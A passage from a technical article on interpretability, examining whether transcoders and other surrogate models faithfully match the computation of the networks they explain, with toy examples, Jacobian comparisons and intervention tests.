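to the output. With λ = 2 and b = 5, for example, the feature's activation on p is 2 × 3 − 5 = 1, so it produces the correct output by itself. The original's mechanism needs three active units for the same input, so the sparsity penalty favours the datapoint feature. The transcoder still had features for the three individual numbers, but it had rotated them so that they stayed silent on p.

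The original network treats p like any other input, so the transcoder has memorised something that the original did not. We can't detect this from the reconstruction error on p, because the transcoder's output there is correct. If we lower the first number in p to 0.9, the original returns 0.9, 1 and 1, while the datapoint feature alone would return 0.8, 0.8 and 0.8.

Olah measures memorisation by taking the length of a feature's output on p in the direction of p and subtracting its largest output in any one of the three places. A feature that produces all of p scores √3 − 1, or about 0.73, while one that produces only the first number scores zero. Memorisation depended on how often p was repeated multiplied by how strongly training rewarded sparsity. Both repetition and a reward for sparsity are normal for a real transcoder, since text contains many repeated passages. But a real model may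 have memorised some of those passages itself, in which case a datapoint feature would be faithful.

### Comparing Jacobians

The Jacobian measures how outputs respond to small changes in the input, and it differs between the two mechanisms. At p, each of the first three inputs to the original affects only the matching output, so the original's Jacobian has 1s in the first three diagonal positions and 0s elsewhere. The datapoint feature's Jacobian has λ in all nine positions of the top-left 3×3 block, because each of the three inputs affects all three outputs.

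Olah's remedy is to add the squared difference between the two Jacobians to the training loss. Computing whole Jacobians would be very expensive, so the method multiplies both by a random vector v and penalises

‖J_MLP v − J_transcoder v‖².

If the entries of v are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, the average of this quantity equals the sum of the squared differences between the matrices' entries. Training with the penalty eliminated the datapoint feature, but the features for the three individual numbers remained slightly rotated.

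A transcoder could also match the Jacobian misleadingly by learning features with large weights and very negative biases. These features are barely active, so some sparsity penalties hardly affect them, but they have large slopes. A perfect match may also be undesirable in a real network. Olah expects that if the network spreads one feature over ten neurons that also represent other features, the Jacobian will have one large component for that feature and nine small ones that a sparse explanation should leave out. Olah presents all this as preliminary and asks readers to treat it with low confidence.

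Shabalin and Piotrowski compared Jacobians for real transcoders. They note that this tests faithfulness only to first order, and that they did not test what happens under interventions.

Knowing the true mechanism allows a more direct check of the surrogate. In *Sparse Transformer* (2026), a transcoder reached a normalised squared error of 0.01, but its output vectors had an average cosine similarity of only 0.709 with the true ones, an angle of about 45 degrees. An SAE did worse on both measures, with an error of 0.038 and a similarity of 0.465. Training on the layer's input and output therefore seems to help recover its mechanism, but the transcoder still missed much of it despite an error of only 1%.

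### A two-step circuit rewritten as one step

Olah argues that an ordinary transcoder can diverge only to a limited extent from the original network's computation, because it has to reproduce the original's activations after each nonlinear step. A cross-layer transcoder can diverge more, because a feature in the first layer can write directly to the tenth, using one nonlinearity where the original uses ten.

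Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, tested whether a transcoder would use this freedom. They set the weights of a two-layer network by hand so that it computed

(a XOR b) AND (c XOR d),

where each input is 1 or −1 and XOR is true when its two inputs differ. The first layer has four neurons:

- e = ReLU(a − b − 1)
- f = ReLU(b − a − 1)
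- g = ReLU(c − d − 1)
- h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

The second layer has one neuron, i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1). If a = 1 and b = −1, then e is 1. If c and d also differ, either g or h is 1, and i = 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. If only one pair differs, i is 0. Each of the nine values has its own direction in the residual stream, so we know what the network is computing.

Lange and colleagues trained a cross-layer transcoder with 32 features per layer on all 16 possible inputs. With enough pressure towards sparsity, it reconstructed both layers perfectly without ever activating a second-layer feature. It used only eight first-layer features, which acted as a kind of lookup table. Four of them corresponded to the four inputs for which the answer is true, and the other four detected cases in which one XOR was false. A transcoder trained separately for each layer also reconstructed everything, but it kept the two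 steps, and its second-layer features read only from e, f, g and h.

The cross-layer transcoder's circuit therefore suggests that the answer comes directly from the inputs, but the original network can't produce the answer when the connection between its two layers is cut.

Training for sparsity encourages this shortcut. Some cross-layer transcoders are allowed a fixed number of active features, and an active feature can write to more layers without using up more of that allowance. Others are trained with a penalty that grows with the length of the vector formed by concatenating a feature's output vectors. If each output vector has length 1, the concatenated vector of a feature that writes to nine layers has length √9 = 3, whereas nine separate features that each write to one layer have a total length of 9.

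Lange and colleagues consider the objection that a shallow network usually needs many more units to imitate a deep one, which should push the transcoder towards the deep network's real steps. They accept that this may happen when there are more inputs than a lookup table can hold. Their toy network has only 16 inputs, so it shows that the shortcut is possible and that the penalty can favour it, but not how often this happens in a language model.

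### Signs of the shortcut in language models

Lange and colleagues trained cross-layer and per-layer transcoders on GPT-2 small, with 10,000 features per layer. In the cross-layer version, the first layer often had more than three times as many active features as later layers. In the per-layer version, which they also trained jointly across layers, all layers had similar numbers of active features. They also traced predictions on a few dozen prompts in Gemma 2 2B, using published transcoders. In the cross-layer graphs, nearly all the contribution to the top prediction came from the first two layers, while in the per-layer graphs the contribution built up roughly evenly with depth.

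The two tools also led to different explanations of how Gemma completes a memorised software licence, where "sell" follows "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or". In the per-layer graph, features for lists of present-tense verbs combined with features for forms of "sell". The verb features were active on 11 of 20 new prompts containing such lists and on none of 20 controls. Suppressing the verb features changed the prediction from "sell" to "selling", and had a similar effect on a licence the researchers had made up. The cross-layer graph had no counterpart to these features and made the prediction look like pure memorisation.

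The steering result is evidence that the verb features correspond to something general in the model. But pushing activations along a direction can change the output even if the model doesn't normally use that direction to produce it. Lange and colleagues acknowledge that the cross-layer account could be correct in this case, and that the intermediate step could be an artifact of the per-layer transcoders.

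Ameisen and colleagues had already reported a possible case of a surrogate matching the original through a different computation. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", per-layer transcoders showed features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforcing one another over several layers, but the cross-layer graph did not. They acknowledge that collapsing such chains is unfaithful to the extent that the original model really contains these interactions. In two open cross-layer transcoders, Shabalin and Piotrowski found that features that relied more on writing to later layers tended to match the original's neurons less well, with correlations from −0.59 to −0.93. They call their evidence preliminary.

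Lange and colleagues' preferred fix is to penalise the output vectors for each layer separately, so that writing to nine layers incurs about nine times the penalty of writing to one, but they had not tried it. A commenter on their work who tried this penalty on Qwen 3 saw little change in how active features were spread across layers. Another proposal is to let each feature write only to the next few layers, which would rule out the longest shortcuts and reduce the compute needed for training.

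### Would unfamiliar inputs reveal the difference?

The same commenters disagreed with the researchers about what counts as unfaithful. One argued that faithfulness is about behaviour on unfamiliar data, and asked for inputs on which the toy transcoder and the original gave very different outputs. The commenter thought such inputs should be easy to find by choosing values other than 1 and −1.

One of the researchers replied that two different circuits could agree even on unfamiliar inputs. For example, a network could multiply by repeated addition or by the method taught in school, and both would always be right. The commenter did not dispute the definition, but cared about unfaithfulness only if it led to wrong predictions about new inputs. Another commenter doubted that the circuit mattered if a one-layer transcoder could do the whole task. The reply was that a transcoder's purpose is to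 teach us how the original network solved it.

We can check the disagreement on a simpler shortcut than the one the transcoder learned. Keep e, f, g and h as they are, but compute i directly from the inputs with four units, one for each choice of signs:

i = Σ ReLU(±(a − b) ± (c − d) − 3).

For a = 1, b = −1, c = 1 and d = −1, one unit gives 2 + 2 − 3 = 1 and the others give 0. This shortcut agrees with the original on all 16 inputs and on every other input whose values lie between −1 and 1. On these inputs, neither a − b nor c − d can exceed 2 in size, and both formulas give |a − b| + |c − d| − 3 when that is positive and 0 otherwise. Only inputs with values outside this range can distinguish the two. For example, when a = 1.5, b = −1.5 and c = d = 1, the original gives 1 and the shortcut gives 0.

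On data from the familiar range, this surrogate would score perfectly on every measure discussed so far, including CKA, FVU, top-1 agreement and KL divergence. New inputs may or may not expose the different mechanism, depending on which ones someone tries.

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers with most weights set to zero, then pruned them to the few parts needed for a task. A replication, *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, tested the pruning method on sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", where the next word should be "him" because the first name is male. The two names always had opposite genders during pruning, so a circuit could also succeed by using the second name and choosing the pronoun of the opposite gender.

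Of 100 pruning runs, 77 reached the target loss. Many of the resulting circuits gave the right pronoun almost no probability when both names had the same gender, whereas the full network gave it 0.81 on average. Pruning also found a circuit of about 30 nodes for a nonsense task, predicting "is" after male names and "when" after female ones, with over 95% accuracy. Some nodes changed roles, such as one that responded to male names in the full network and to female names in the pruned one. These circuits had to match only the task's answers, so they can depart from the full network's computation more easily than a transcoder that also has to reconstruct each layer.

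### Making the same change in both networks

Interventions can reveal differences between mechanisms that ordinary inputs do not. In the Boolean example, suppose we run both networks on the familiar input a = 1, b = −1, c = 1 and d = −1, and set e to 0 before the second layer. The original's answer falls from 1 to 0, because i = ReLU(0 + 1 − 1) = 0. The shortcut doesn't use e, so its answer stays at 1.

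When two networks have different coordinates, the researcher first has to decide which activations correspond. A common test, the interchange intervention, takes part of the activations from a run on one input and inserts it into a run on another. For example, if the inserted part carries the gender of a name, the output should change as if only that name had changed. *Interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of these interventions that have the expected effect. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) explains that a perfect score over all possible interventions means that the interventions have the same effect in both models.

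*Model Alignment Search* (Grant, 2025) extends this to pairs of neural networks. The method learns a rotation for each network that gathers the information relevant to behaviour into a few coordinates. It then transfers those coordinates between the networks, in either direction, and leaves the rest unchanged. Grant proposes it partly because of the weaknesses of stitching described earlier.

Ameisen and colleagues ran a large intervention test on their cross-layer transcoders. They used the local replacement model, which is guaranteed to match the original network only until something is changed. They held attention patterns fixed in both networks, made the same change at a single token, and measured how far the activations at each later layer moved from their values without the change.

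One layer after the change, the movements in the two networks had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. These figures are consistent because a vector with a cosine similarity of 0.8 has an error of at least 1 − 0.8² = 0.36 however it is scaled. The discrepancies grew considerably from layer to layer. Larger transcoders were slightly worse at predicting the direction of later movements and much worse at predicting their size. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the size errors arise because the local model freezes the original's normalisation. Per-layer transcoders had similar cosine similarities and a lower squared error one layer after the change, but errors in the largest ones built up somewhat faster after several layers.

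In a narrower test with more encouraging results, the researchers removed features one at a time and compared the effect on later features with the influence predicted by the attribution graph. The rank correlation was 0.72 over 20 prompts. The graphs are therefore useful for choosing which interventions to try, but they don't reliably predict effects many layers away.

Some interventions are also much weaker tests than they look. If a graph shows feature A exciting B, and B exciting C, then with attention held fixed, suppressing A is almost bound to weaken B. The link is a fixed linear effect of A's output on B's input, so the experiment confirms it "for free", as Ameisen and colleagues put it. The real test is whether C and the final output then change as predicted, because here the original network provides independent evidence. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*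 (2026) points out that the features belong to the transcoder, but researchers measure the effect of changing them in the original network's output. A misleading surrogate would tend to predict effects that don't appear.

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues tried this on an entire surrogate network. They trained a weight-sparse transformer together with "bridges", small maps that translate its activations to and from those of an ordinary four-layer transformer. One channel in the sparse network recorded whether a string in computer code had opened with a single or double quotation mark. They gave the networks a double-quoted string, changed that channel to represent a single-quoted one, and translated the change into the ordinary network. The ordinary network's probability of closing the string with a single quotation mark rose steeply. A similar test, on whether a line of code should end with a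 colon, had a weaker effect. The researchers picked both channels by hand and describe the work as preliminary.

*CAuSE* (2025) directly trains a surrogate classifier to match the original network's outputs when corresponding activations are changed in both networks. As with the bridging loss, convincing evidence would come from tests not used in training.

### Surrogates used only for prediction

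None of this matters to someone who only needs the original's answers. A student that runs on a phone in place of its teacher can use any mechanism, provided its outputs are close enough on the inputs the phone will receive. The same goes for a surrogate that uses little compute to estimate which inputs will make a large model fail. It needs a test of its outputs on the inputs it will receive, but a low CKA or a strange internal circuit is no reason to reject it. In the Boolean example, a user whose inputs always stay between −1 and 1 would never get a wrong answer from the shortcut.

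The commenter who cared only about unfamiliar inputs was defending a broader version of this view, which seems right for predicting a fixed network's outputs. But people also use explanations to decide what to change in a network. Someone who trusted the shortcut would wrongly expect the original network to keep working after its second-layer neuron was pruned.
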